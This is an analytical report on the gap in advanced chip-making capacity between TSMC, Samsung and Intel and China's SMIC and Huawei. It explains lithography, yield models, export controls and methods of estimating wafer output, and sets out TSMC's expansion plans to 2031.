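# Projecting the chip-making gap between TSMC, Samsung and Intel and China's SMIC and Huawei, 2026 to 2031

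## What is being compared and why it matters for AI

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, will ship processors in 2026 with the combined arithmetic speed of about 23 million H100s, a chip it began selling in 2022. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output (both figures are medians). Nvidia owns no chip factories and has its processors made by TSMC of Taiwan, while Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The gap in manufacturing is even wider. SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association, forecast that world capacity for advanced chips would reach 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026, while sources in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put China's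 output at fewer than 20,000.

AI developers need these chips in very large numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of them, and the number used to train a typical leading model was already rising then (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and bar Chinese designers from using foreign factories to make their own. The chips Chinese AI companies can obtain therefore depend increasingly on what Chinese factories can make. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than a lack of design skill.

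### How a factory makes a chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin round slices of very pure silicon that are 300 mm across at advanced factories. A chip factory, or fab, processes the whole wafer at once, in hundreds of steps that lay down material and cut patterns into it. The usual measure of a fab's size is the number of wafers it can start each month. A published figure may refer to current output, the capacity of the installed machines, or a target for a later year, and it is of little use unless the reader knows which.

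Lithography is the step that prints the patterns. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, a stencil that holds the pattern for one layer. The fab then develops the coating, which opens gaps in it, and etches away the material under the gaps. Finally, it washes off the coating and begins the next layer. The first layers form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and later layers form the metal wiring that connects them.

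Machines then cut the wafer into dies, rectangular pieces of silicon that each hold one copy of the circuit. Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall evenly across the wafer with density D, the chance that a die of area A has no defects is roughly e^(−AD), so yield drops exponentially as dies get bigger. For illustration, at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 mm² would work about 26 percent of the time, and a die of 400 mm² about 45 percent. Those are roughly the sizes of the processor dies in the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chips of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to a smaller die because SMIC's yields were low.

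### EUV and immersion DUV

The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the pattern a lithography machine can print. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). They also use immersion, a technique that puts a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which improves the resolution, according to the tutorial *DUV vs. EUV*. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, says these machines can print features of 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print features of 13 nm, or 8 nm in the newest models.

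Only ASML sells EUV machines. Each one makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use EUV for the most intricate layers of their leading chips and DUV for the rest. In June 2026, after American officials worried that an EUV machine might have reached China, ASML denied ever having shipped one there, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* by Shah, Dey and Peverieri.

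All of China's advanced chips therefore depend on immersion DUV and on multipatterning, which builds up a single layer in several passes to get features finer than one exposure allows. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC had probably patterned it. To form the fins, the upright ridges of silicon in each transistor, SMIC appears to have printed guide lines 128 nm apart, coated their sides, and then removed the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating these steps doubled the number again and reduced the spacing to 32 nm.

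Each extra pass in multiple patterning adds cost and another chance for a pattern to land slightly out of line with the one below. It also takes up machine time, so a fab gets fewer finished wafers from the same equipment. IEEE's overview *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes that EUV can reach such fine detail without the most complex multi-pass sequences. The lack of EUV therefore affects how many chips China can make as well as how good they are.

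### The producers

The first group in this comparison is TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Intel and South Korea's Samsung also make chips they design themselves. Only Intel is American, but all three buy their EUV machines from ASML and sell under American export rules, so this report calls them "US-aligned producers".

SMIC leads the Chinese side. It made its first 7 nm-class chips in Shanghai and has been repeating the method at its Beijing plants, according to Nikkei Asia. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, made only older kinds of chip until central and local governments pressed it to join the effort. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong on government orders. In southern China, PengXinWei runs research and pilot production lines for Huawei's chips. Huawei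 and the Dongguan city government also support Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, which was founded in late 2023 and has yet to prove that it can make advanced chips in quantity.

Huawei, best known for phones and network equipment, also designs chips, and this report groups it with SMIC because SMIC manufactures chips for it. Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, but export controls ended that relationship and Huawei had to find another manufacturer. It returned to producing its own phone processors in 2023, with SMIC as the fab. Its Ascend AI chips have also been moving to SMIC, although many of the processor dies in the 910C reportedly still came from TSMC. Chinese officials help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, and Nikkei Asia's sources say that Huawei comes first, ahead of Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. SMIC's output already includes the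 Ascend processors it makes, so adding Huawei's chips to that output would count much of the same silicon twice.

Huawei's role in manufacturing is growing too. It backs the southern fabs and has given Hua Hong technical help. A forecast of SMIC alone could miss a good part of China's growth, especially later in the decade.

### Which chips count as advanced

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but they no longer do, and Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading them as generation labels, like "4G" and "5G". SMIC's names are even vaguer. Its N+2 process belongs to the 7 nm class, N+3 is the successor that Huawei uses for its newest chips, and N+4 has not arrived yet.

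People disagree about what to call N+3. Nikkei Asia describes it as an enhanced 7 nm process that SMIC intends to perform like a 5 nm one. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on measurements by the chip-analysis company TechInsights, places it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner put its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process. They also show that a single dimension can mislead. The finest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, but N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into a given area than the densest version of Intel's process. Two separate teardowns are better evidence than a label, and both put N+3 in the 7 nm class.

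The comparison depends heavily on how "advanced" is defined. If it means the 7 nm class and better, N+2 and N+3 both count, and China has a small but real share of world capacity. If it means the 5 nm class and better, China's current capacity is close to zero, so a ratio is almost uninformative. That would change with N+4, for which Ahmad and Wagner project about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's N5. An analyst who accepted the "5 nm" label for N+3 would also count it under the narrower definition and get a different result for the same fabs.

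Even the two wafer figures at the start are not quite comparable. SEMI counts capacity at 7 nm and below, whereas Nikkei Asia counts chips up to 10 nm as advanced. If this difference has any effect, it makes China look slightly stronger than it is.

### The controls so far

The gap owes much to a series of government decisions:

- June 2019: ASML's licence to ship a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, expired unused. The Dutch government then declined to renew it, after an American lobbying campaign that Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* traces back to 2018.
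- December 2020: The U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers now needed a licence to sell to it, and for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below the department would presume to refuse.
- October 2022: The United States banned exports of powerful AI chips to China, restricted Chinese designers' access to foreign fabs, and limited sales of chipmaking tools, components and design software. It tightened these rules a year later.
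- May and June 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands announced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment.
- December 2024: American controls reached high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it, by Epoch AI's count.

The first of these decisions probably mattered most, but it was quite narrow. It blocked EUV machines and left older DUV machines on sale, and ASML expected its Chinese revenue to rise in 2020. SMIC later built its 7 nm-class processes with DUV. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress since April 2026, would press allied governments to align their controls with Washington's.

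### From machine to compute

Several stages separate a lithography machine from a working AI system, and each has its own losses. Lithography machines and the other tools in the fab limit the number of wafers, and some of the dies on those wafers are defective. A packaging plant then joins one or more good processor dies to HBM, stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. This step is called advanced packaging. In most AI chips, the parts sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon full of fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. Packages can also fail, and one bad joint may waste every good part inside.

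In rough form, the number of AI chips that a country can make in a year is the smaller of two quantities, less whatever fails in packaging:

- wafers per month × 12 × share of wafers used for AI × dies per wafer × yield ÷ processor dies per chip
- HBM stacks available in the year ÷ stacks per chip

Multiplying the result by the speed of each chip gives total compute, usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated arithmetic speed of one H100. This rating is theoretical and doesn't account for software or memory speed.

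Epoch AI considers memory the tighter of the two limits for Huawei in 2026, which is in slight tension with Liang and Li's emphasis on SMIC's wafers. Both may be right, but for different chips. About half of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects this year use a slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM, and for those the supply of processor dies could well be the tighter limit.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts wafers, finished AI chips or compute. In wafers, the world outside China leads by more than fifty to one. In finished AI chips, Nvidia leads Huawei by only about four to one, 5.9 million against 1.5 million. Much of the difference between these ratios must come from the phone and computer processors that fill a large part of the US-aligned fabs, and from the foreign dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled. In compute, Nvidia's lead widens to about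 twenty-six to one, because its average chip this year has the compute of nearly four H100s and the average Ascend has that of about 0.6.

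## How chip output is estimated from machines, factories and plans

SMIC does not publish how many 7 nm-class wafers it starts each month, and TSMC breaks down its revenue by node but not its wafers, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate. Some analysts count lithography machines and work out how many wafers they could print. Others add up the capacity that companies have announced for their fabs. Still others start from finished products and work back to the number of wafers needed to make them. These methods can give very different answers for the same company, mainly because they measure different things.

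### Counting lithography machines

A wafer passes through a lithography machine, or scanner, once for every exposure, and an advanced wafer needs dozens of exposures. If scanners are the slowest part of a fab, its capacity is:

- wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours × utilisation ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" is the number of wafers a scanner can expose in an hour, with one exposure each. Utilisation is the share of the month the scanner spends on production.

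Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis did this calculation for EUV on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He estimated that an EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV. A month has about 730 hours, so one machine makes about 49,000 passes a month, enough for roughly 2,500 wafers. Patel also estimated that the chips for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest data-centre hardware need about 2 million EUV passes, which is what three and a half machines make in a year.

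Estimating China's output requires the speed of an immersion machine. China's fabs rely heavily on ASML's NXT:1980Di, which dates from 2015. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China has imported this model in large numbers, and it can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning. In 2020, AnandTech's *TSMC* gave the top speed of DUV scanners as 275 wafers an hour. That is a better figure for machines of this age than ASML's rating for its current flagship, which Tom's Hardware reports as 330 wafers an hour.

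Scanners rarely reach their rated speed in a working fab. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is less than half of the 170 that ASML claimed for a new EUV model in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *AMSL*, which reported that claim, expected commercial speeds to be lower, depending on downtime and on how much light each exposure needs, and put the machine's availability at 75 to 85 percent. Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* instead infers speed from an order by the memory maker SK hynix for about 40 EUV machines, mainly for one new generation of memory. It multiplies SK hynix's wafer target by the number of EUV layers, then divides by the number of machines and the hours they run, to get the speed that the company must be expecting. This estimate would be too low if some of the machines were spares or meant for later growth.

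The most uncertain input is the number of exposures. ASML forecast in 2014 that a 7 nm chip would need 34 lithography steps with immersion machines and nine with EUV, according to a news report quoted in *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*, a 2014 forum discussion. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018.

A more recent comparison, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives about 19 multipatterning masks for a 7 nm process without EUV and about 10 for one with it. But that count stops at the second layer of metal wiring, and SMIC's chips have layers above it that are also hard to print. In the N+3 chip that Ahmad and Wagner cut open, the wires in the next layer are 44 nm apart, too close for a single immersion exposure. The wires in the three layers after that are about 80 nm apart, near the limit of what one exposure can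 print. The number of immersion passes is therefore probably well above 19, and 34 is a reasonable central guess.

Some published counts are much higher. Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (2024) lists 75 to 80 DUV layers for N7+, the first TSMC process to use EUV. That number can't be used directly in the formula because DUV also includes older non-immersion machines, which fabs use for coarser layers. Silicon Matter's more useful finding is that TSMC used EUV for only four or five layers of N7+, and these replaced 10 to 12 DUV exposures.

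With these inputs, one immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour for 90 percent of the month makes about 181,000 passes. That is enough for about 5,300 wafers a month at 34 passes per wafer, or 9,500 at 19 passes. If the scanner ran at only 60 percent of its rated speed and each wafer needed 34 passes, it could process about 3,200. The estimate for a single machine can thus vary threefold, and uncertainty about the number of machines widens the range further.

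Each scanner would also support fewer wafers on a more advanced process. Silicon Matter estimates that EUV replaced 30 to 40 DUV exposures at TSMC's 5 nm node, N5, compared with 10 to 12 at N7+. A fab trying to match N5 without EUV would have to do those exposures with DUV. If everything else stayed the same, the number of passes would rise from 34 to about 58, and a scanner that could support 5,300 wafers a month would support about 3,100. SMIC could therefore lose wafer capacity by moving to a better process, even if all its machines kept running.

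### Why the machine count gives a ceiling

The formula gives how many wafers the scanners could print if they did nothing else and every other tool kept up. Neither condition holds in China. Fabs there also use their immersion machines for memory and older kinds of processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has no EUV machines and relies on immersion multipatterning for its newer products, so its growth depends more on scanners than on factory space, as Tom's Hardware points out.

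China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count. By a crude calculation, these could support more than half a million 7 nm-class wafers a month, even at 3,200 wafers each. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's actual output of advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. No reasonable change to the assumed speed or number of exposures could explain a gap that large, so most of the machines must be doing other work, and some may be unsuitable for 7 nm.

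Other tools can run short before the scanners do, because multipatterning adds work for them that the lithography formula leaves out. In Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction, the scanner prints the guide lines for N+3's fins in one pass, but the deposition and etching machines have to process the wafer several times to turn those lines into fins. Further masks then cut the fins to length, and inspection tools have to check that each pattern lines up with the one below. The same capacity formula applies to every type of tool, with visits per wafer in place of exposures, and the type with the lowest capacity limits the whole fab's output.

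A scanner also needs a coater track, a machine that applies, bakes and develops the light-sensitive coating. Fabs buy the two together because they have to match. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for these tracks in 2022, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemical that immersion machines need, according to Tom's Hardware. An output estimate based only on the number of scanners would miss a shortage of either.

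The machine count is still valuable because scanners are large, expensive and hard to hide, and very few companies make them. It works best for ruling out forecasts that would require more exposures than a country's scanners can deliver, though a forecast within that limit may still be far too high.

### Counting fabs and announced capacity

A new fab begins as a shell, meaning the building and its clean rooms. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. The owner then installs and tests machines, often in stages, so a fab with room for 50,000 wafers a month may have tools for only 20,000. During the ramp that follows, engineers increase the number of wafers started while trying to get rid of defects. Grunewald and Phenicie note that companies usually start a new process with small volumes, called "risk production", and expand only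 after refining it.

The same fab can therefore have three different capacity figures:

- Target: what the owner plans to reach by some future date, often after buying machines it doesn't have yet.
- Installed capacity: what the machines already in place could process if the fab ran fully.
- Output: the wafers the fab actually processes.

Fabs usually produce less than their installed capacity. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put long-run average utilisation at about 80 percent. ASML predicted that about 10 percent of the world's installed capacity would be inefficient by 2030, partly because governments want chip factories of their own. Patel and Ahmad calculated that this could lower average utilisation to about 73 percent, but they doubted that the industry would add so many underused machines.

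The wafer comparison between China and the rest of the world mixes capacity with output. SEMI's figure of 1.16 million advanced wafers a month is for capacity, while Nikkei Asia's 20,000 for China is for output. The ratio between them is 58 to 1, but it would fall to 46 to 1 if the world's advanced fabs ran at 80 percent of capacity. The right adjustment is probably smaller now, since TSMC has been telling customers that it is sold out. Chinese chip designers are also competing for every advanced wafer they can get, so if SMIC has idle machines, the cause is more likely to be missing tools or process problems than a lack of orders.

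Estimates for SMIC differ by much more than normal utilisation could explain. A projection in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* put SMIC at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice what Nikkei Asia's sources reported for all of China. Either SMIC was using less than half its capacity, one of the figures was wrong, or the two figures measured different things.

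Timing can also cause errors. A forecast of "40,000 wafers a month in 2027" often refers to the rate at the end of the year, so a growing fab will have started far fewer than 480,000 wafers that year. Epoch AI therefore treats the memory-wafer forecasts it uses as year-end rates. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the AI chip.

SMIC may take much longer than TSMC to make chips. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs six months to process a wafer and two more months for packaging and assembly, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm-class wafer and 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging. Multipatterning may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because TSMC's first 7 nm processes also used no EUV and were still much quicker. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may have fewer high-end scanners, or slower and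 less automated fabs.

When a fab runs at a steady rate, chips come out as fast as wafers go in, however long the delay between the two. But during a ramp, a long delay greatly reduces the year's output. Suppose a fab grows steadily from nothing to 20,000 wafers a month at the end of its first year and 40,000 at the end of its second. Multiplying the final rate by twelve gives 480,000 wafers for the second year, but the fab would actually start 360,000. It would finish only 260,000 that year with a five-month delay, and 200,000 with JP Morgan's eight months. With the eight-month delay, multiplying the final rate by twelve would overestimate the year's chips by a factor of 2.4.

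Most errors in fab counting overstate capacity, because companies and local governments have reasons to announce ambitious targets and machines arrive late. Undisclosed fabs are the exception. Huawei's partners in southern China disclose little, so a list of announced projects could miss some capacity entirely.

### From wafers to working chips

Getting from wafers to chips takes two more formulas. The first gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is:

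- dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

The formula's first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 459 phone processors of 137 mm², or 143 AI processor dies of 400 mm². Real counts are slightly lower because the formula ignores the gaps left for cutting and the wafer's unusable rim.

The second is the Poisson yield model introduced earlier, Y = e^(−AD), where A is die area and D is defect density. It can give a rough estimate of one chip's yield from the yield of another made on the same process. Epoch AI applied it to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die. If 70 percent of these dies work, the process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies, which are close to the largest a scanner can print, would then work.

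Epoch AI assumed the 70 percent for illustration. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, while the newest Ascends use N+3, a harder process that may well have more defects. On the other hand, Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis put the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm process at about 0.14 defects per cm², roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. At that density, a third of the 800 mm² dies would work.

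The following example is this report's own arithmetic. Suppose a company devotes 20,000 wafers a month to an AI chip with two 400 mm² dies, about the size of those in the Ascend 950, and has the 0.26 defects per square centimetre implied by Epoch AI's phone chip:

1. Each wafer holds 143 dies.
2. About 35 percent of them work, which leaves 50 or 51.
3. Two dies go into each chip, so a wafer yields about 25 chips.
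4. At 240,000 wafers a year, the total is about 6 million chips.

This estimate doesn't account for any losses in packaging or for the supply of memory, which may not be enough for so many chips. Tom's Hardware similarly reports that analysts think 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for several million chips a year.

The answer depends heavily on yield, as the table shows for the same 20,000 wafers:

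| Case | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Chips per wafer | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's defect density | 0.14 | 57% | 41 | 9.8 million |
| Main example | 0.26 | 35% | 25 | 6.1 million |
| Yield halved | 0.43 | 18% | 13 | 3.0 million |
| Defect density doubled | 0.52 | 12% | 9 | 2.1 million |

Halving the yield halves the number of chips, but doubling the defect density removes almost two-thirds of them, because yield falls exponentially as defects increase. Using one published defect density instead of the other raises the estimate from 6 million chips to nearly 10 million, with the same machines, fabs and wafers.

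The Poisson model is also rather pessimistic about large dies because it assumes that defects occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster, ruining a few dies and sparing others. A common correction is Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a lower α means more clustering. With α set at 2 for illustration, the same 70 percent yield on the phone chip implies 22 percent on the 800 mm² die instead of 12, and 41 percent on the 400 mm² die instead of 35.

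Designers can also sell some faulty dies. An AI processor contains many copies of the same core, so the designer can switch off a broken one and sell the die as a slightly slower chip. But some dies without any visible defect run too slowly or use too much power, and these count as losses. The "yield" in a news report may or may not count either group as good dies, so two sources can correctly give different yields for the same wafer.

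### Working back from products

Products provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's plans. In a teardown, engineers take a device apart and study its chips to learn who made a die, how large it is and roughly which process was used to make it. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 put the die at about 140 mm² and identified the layers where SMIC had probably used double or quadruple patterning. This is very good evidence that SMIC can make the chip, but a teardown of one phone can't show how many SMIC has made.

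For that, analysts need shipments or revenue. With a shipment figure, the earlier sum runs in reverse:

- wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of all versions. At 25 chips per wafer, making them would take around 3,500 wafers a month, or 7,000 if the yield were half as high. Both are well below the roughly 20,000 that China reportedly makes. Phones probably use a large part of the rest. At a 70 percent yield, every 10 million phone processors of the Kirin 9020's size would take another 2,600 wafers a month, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones.

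This method can go badly wrong if the product contains foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had used shell companies to order from TSMC despite American sanctions. SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim estimate that it obtained about 3 million dies this way in 2024, Tom's Hardware reports, enough for around 1.5 million 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Even at two dies each, those would have needed 1.6 million dies, just over half the TSMC stockpile. An estimate that assumed SMIC had made them all could therefore have greatly overstated its output.

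Revenue is a less direct measure of wafer output, because it has to be divided by a price that outsiders seldom know. Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how much advanced memory had been smuggled into China. It treated two distributors' revenue above its normal level as sales of smuggled memory and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". TSMC's reported revenue from each node has the same problem, because higher prices can raise it even if TSMC makes no more wafers.

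Published estimates vary widely, which shows how little outsiders can determine about chip output. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make between 800,000 and 850,000 large Ascend dies for Huawei in 2026. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get more than 5 million in the last quarter of that year alone if SMIC gave half of its advanced capacity to Ascends, even at a yield below 50 percent.

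The second figure, 5 million good dies, doesn't fit the capacity and yield quoted beside it unless it covers more than one quarter. SMIC's projected capacity for 2026 was 60,000 wafers a month, so half of it over three months would be 90,000 wafers. At about 80 dies of 665 mm² per wafer, that is 7.2 million dies, and getting 5 million good ones would require a yield of 69 percent. A 50 percent yield would give 3.6 million good dies, and the two defect densities used earlier would give between 1.3 million and 2.9 million.

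## TSMC, Samsung and Intel: capacity and plans

TSMC makes most of the advanced chips on the US-aligned side. Estimates of its capacity are much more precise than those for Samsung and Intel, which don't publish capacity by node. TSMC reports revenue by node every quarter and announces when new fabs will open, and its suppliers regularly leak wafer counts to the Taiwanese press.

### TSMC's capacity today

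TSMC's 3 nm output reached as much as 175,000 wafers a month in June 2026 but still fell short of demand from AI customers, Sohail reported in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (2026). Supply-chain sources cited in TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) put the year-end target at 180,000.

The 2 nm figures are less settled. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, and by July 2026 one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*. In August, TechNode reported that TSMC's total would approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. By late September the forecast had risen to 120,000, because Apple, Nvidia and other customers had increased their bookings by 10 to 20 percent, according to 董 (2026), in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*.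 TSMC hasn't confirmed either forecast, but it has confirmed that five 2 nm fabs are ramping up at once, which it had never done before, and that first-year 2 nm output will be 45 percent higher than 3 nm output was in 2023.

TSMC's revenue allows a rough estimate of how many 5 nm and 7 nm wafers it sells. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33 percent of its wafer revenue, 5 nm 28 percent, 7 nm 10 percent and 2 nm 8 percent, according to *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call (张, 2026). If a 5 nm wafer sells for 80 percent of the price of a 3 nm wafer, and a 7 nm wafer for half, then sales of 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm would imply about 185,000 at 5 nm and 105,000 at 7 nm. These estimates depend on the assumed prices. If a 5 nm wafer sold for 70 percent of the 3 nm price, the 5 nm figure would be about 210,000.

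| TSMC node | Wafers per month, end of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 120,000 | Target reported by supply-chain sources |
| 3 nm | 180,000 | Target reported by supply-chain sources |
| 5 nm | about 185,000 | Inferred from revenue |
| 7 nm | about 105,000 | Inferred from revenue |
| Total | about 590,000 | |

TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026). The four newest nodes would therefore account for just under half of its wafers but 79 percent of its wafer revenue.

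TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and moving work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Some of the growth at 3 nm will therefore come out of 5 nm capacity, so a forecast that adds up the announced increases without subtracting the conversions will be too high.

### TSMC's plans to 2031

TSMC used to stop expanding a node once it had reached the planned capacity. It has made an exception for 3 nm because of AI demand, and its schedule now includes four more 3 nm fabs alongside several new processes:

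- First half of 2027: a 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, starts volume production.
- Third quarter of 2027: the second Arizona fab starts on 3 nm, slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. The building is complete and TSMC is installing machines.
- First half of 2028: another 3 nm fab in Tainan starts production.
- 2028: the second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, starts on 3 nm, and A14, the next full node after 2 nm, enters volume production.
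- 2029: two refinements of A14, called A13 and A12, enter volume production.

The "A" in A14 stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, but the name is a label, as "3 nm" is. A14 fits nearly 20 percent more transistors into the same area than 2 nm, and TSMC plans to begin risk production in 2027. A16, which comes between the two, delivers power to the transistors in a new way designed for large data-centre chips. As of October 2025, TSMC had scheduled A16 for the second half of 2026, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

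TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and to grow by 70 percent a year between 2026 and 2028. These rates apply to capacity over the whole year, which in 2026 is much lower than the December rate of 120,000 wafers a month suggests, because the fabs were still ramping up. Applying them to the December rate would give about 350,000 wafers a month in 2028, which is too high. If capacity rose steadily from 40,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 120,000 at the end, it averaged 80,000. Doubling that gives an average of 160,000 in 2027, and two years of 70 percent growth give about 230,000 in 2028. These averages are consistent with a rate of around 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 265,000 a year later.

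For 3 nm, 董 gives an optimistic estimate of 200,000 to 210,000 wafers a month in 2027.

TSMC's spending has grown even faster than its capacity. It spent about $41 billion on fabs and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, then raised that budget to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. It left the budget unchanged in October while raising its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Between 70 and 80 percent of the money goes to advanced processes. TSMC hasn't given a budget for 2027, but 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion from analysts surveyed by Bloomberg.

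A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki, a semiconductor-industry site. A fab that TSMC starts in 2027 may therefore reach full output only between 2030 and 2032. Apart from money spent on machines for existing buildings, most of the large budgets that analysts expect for 2027 and 2028 would affect output in 2030 and 2031, the last two years of the forecast.

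The least certain part of the plan is in the United States. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona programme, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional plants, including packaging plants, but wouldn't give a schedule because it depended on the market. TSMC is also evaluating sites in Texas and talking to Terafab, a chip-factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, about using some of the project's capacity. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC insists on running any plant it uses. None of this has a date, so a cautious forecast would leave it out of the committed total.

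### Samsung and Intel

Samsung started 3 nm production in 2022, before TSMC, but most large customers stayed with TSMC. It makes its most advanced chips in South Korea and has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it disclosed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033. Elon Musk identified Tesla as the customer and said the Taylor fab would make Tesla's next-generation AI6 chip. The contract gives Samsung a reason to finish and equip the fab, but its dollar value isn't enough to work out how many wafers Tesla will buy. Samsung also doesn't publish its yields, so its output of working chips would be uncertain even if the wafer count were known.

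Intel's newest process in volume production is 18A, which it runs at its Arizona site and uses mainly for its own processors. In July 2026 ASML announced that 18A products had entered high-volume production with High-NA EUV, the newest and most precise kind of EUV machine, according to Newsquawk (2026). TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Intel's earlier start gives it experience with the machines but is little indication of its production volume.

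In its quarterly report of July 2025, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it couldn't win a significant outside customer. In February 2025 it said the first of its planned Ohio fabs would begin operating in 2030 or 2031, so Ohio could add little to output before the forecast ends in 2031. Intel still uses Oregon mainly to develop processes before moving them to other sites.

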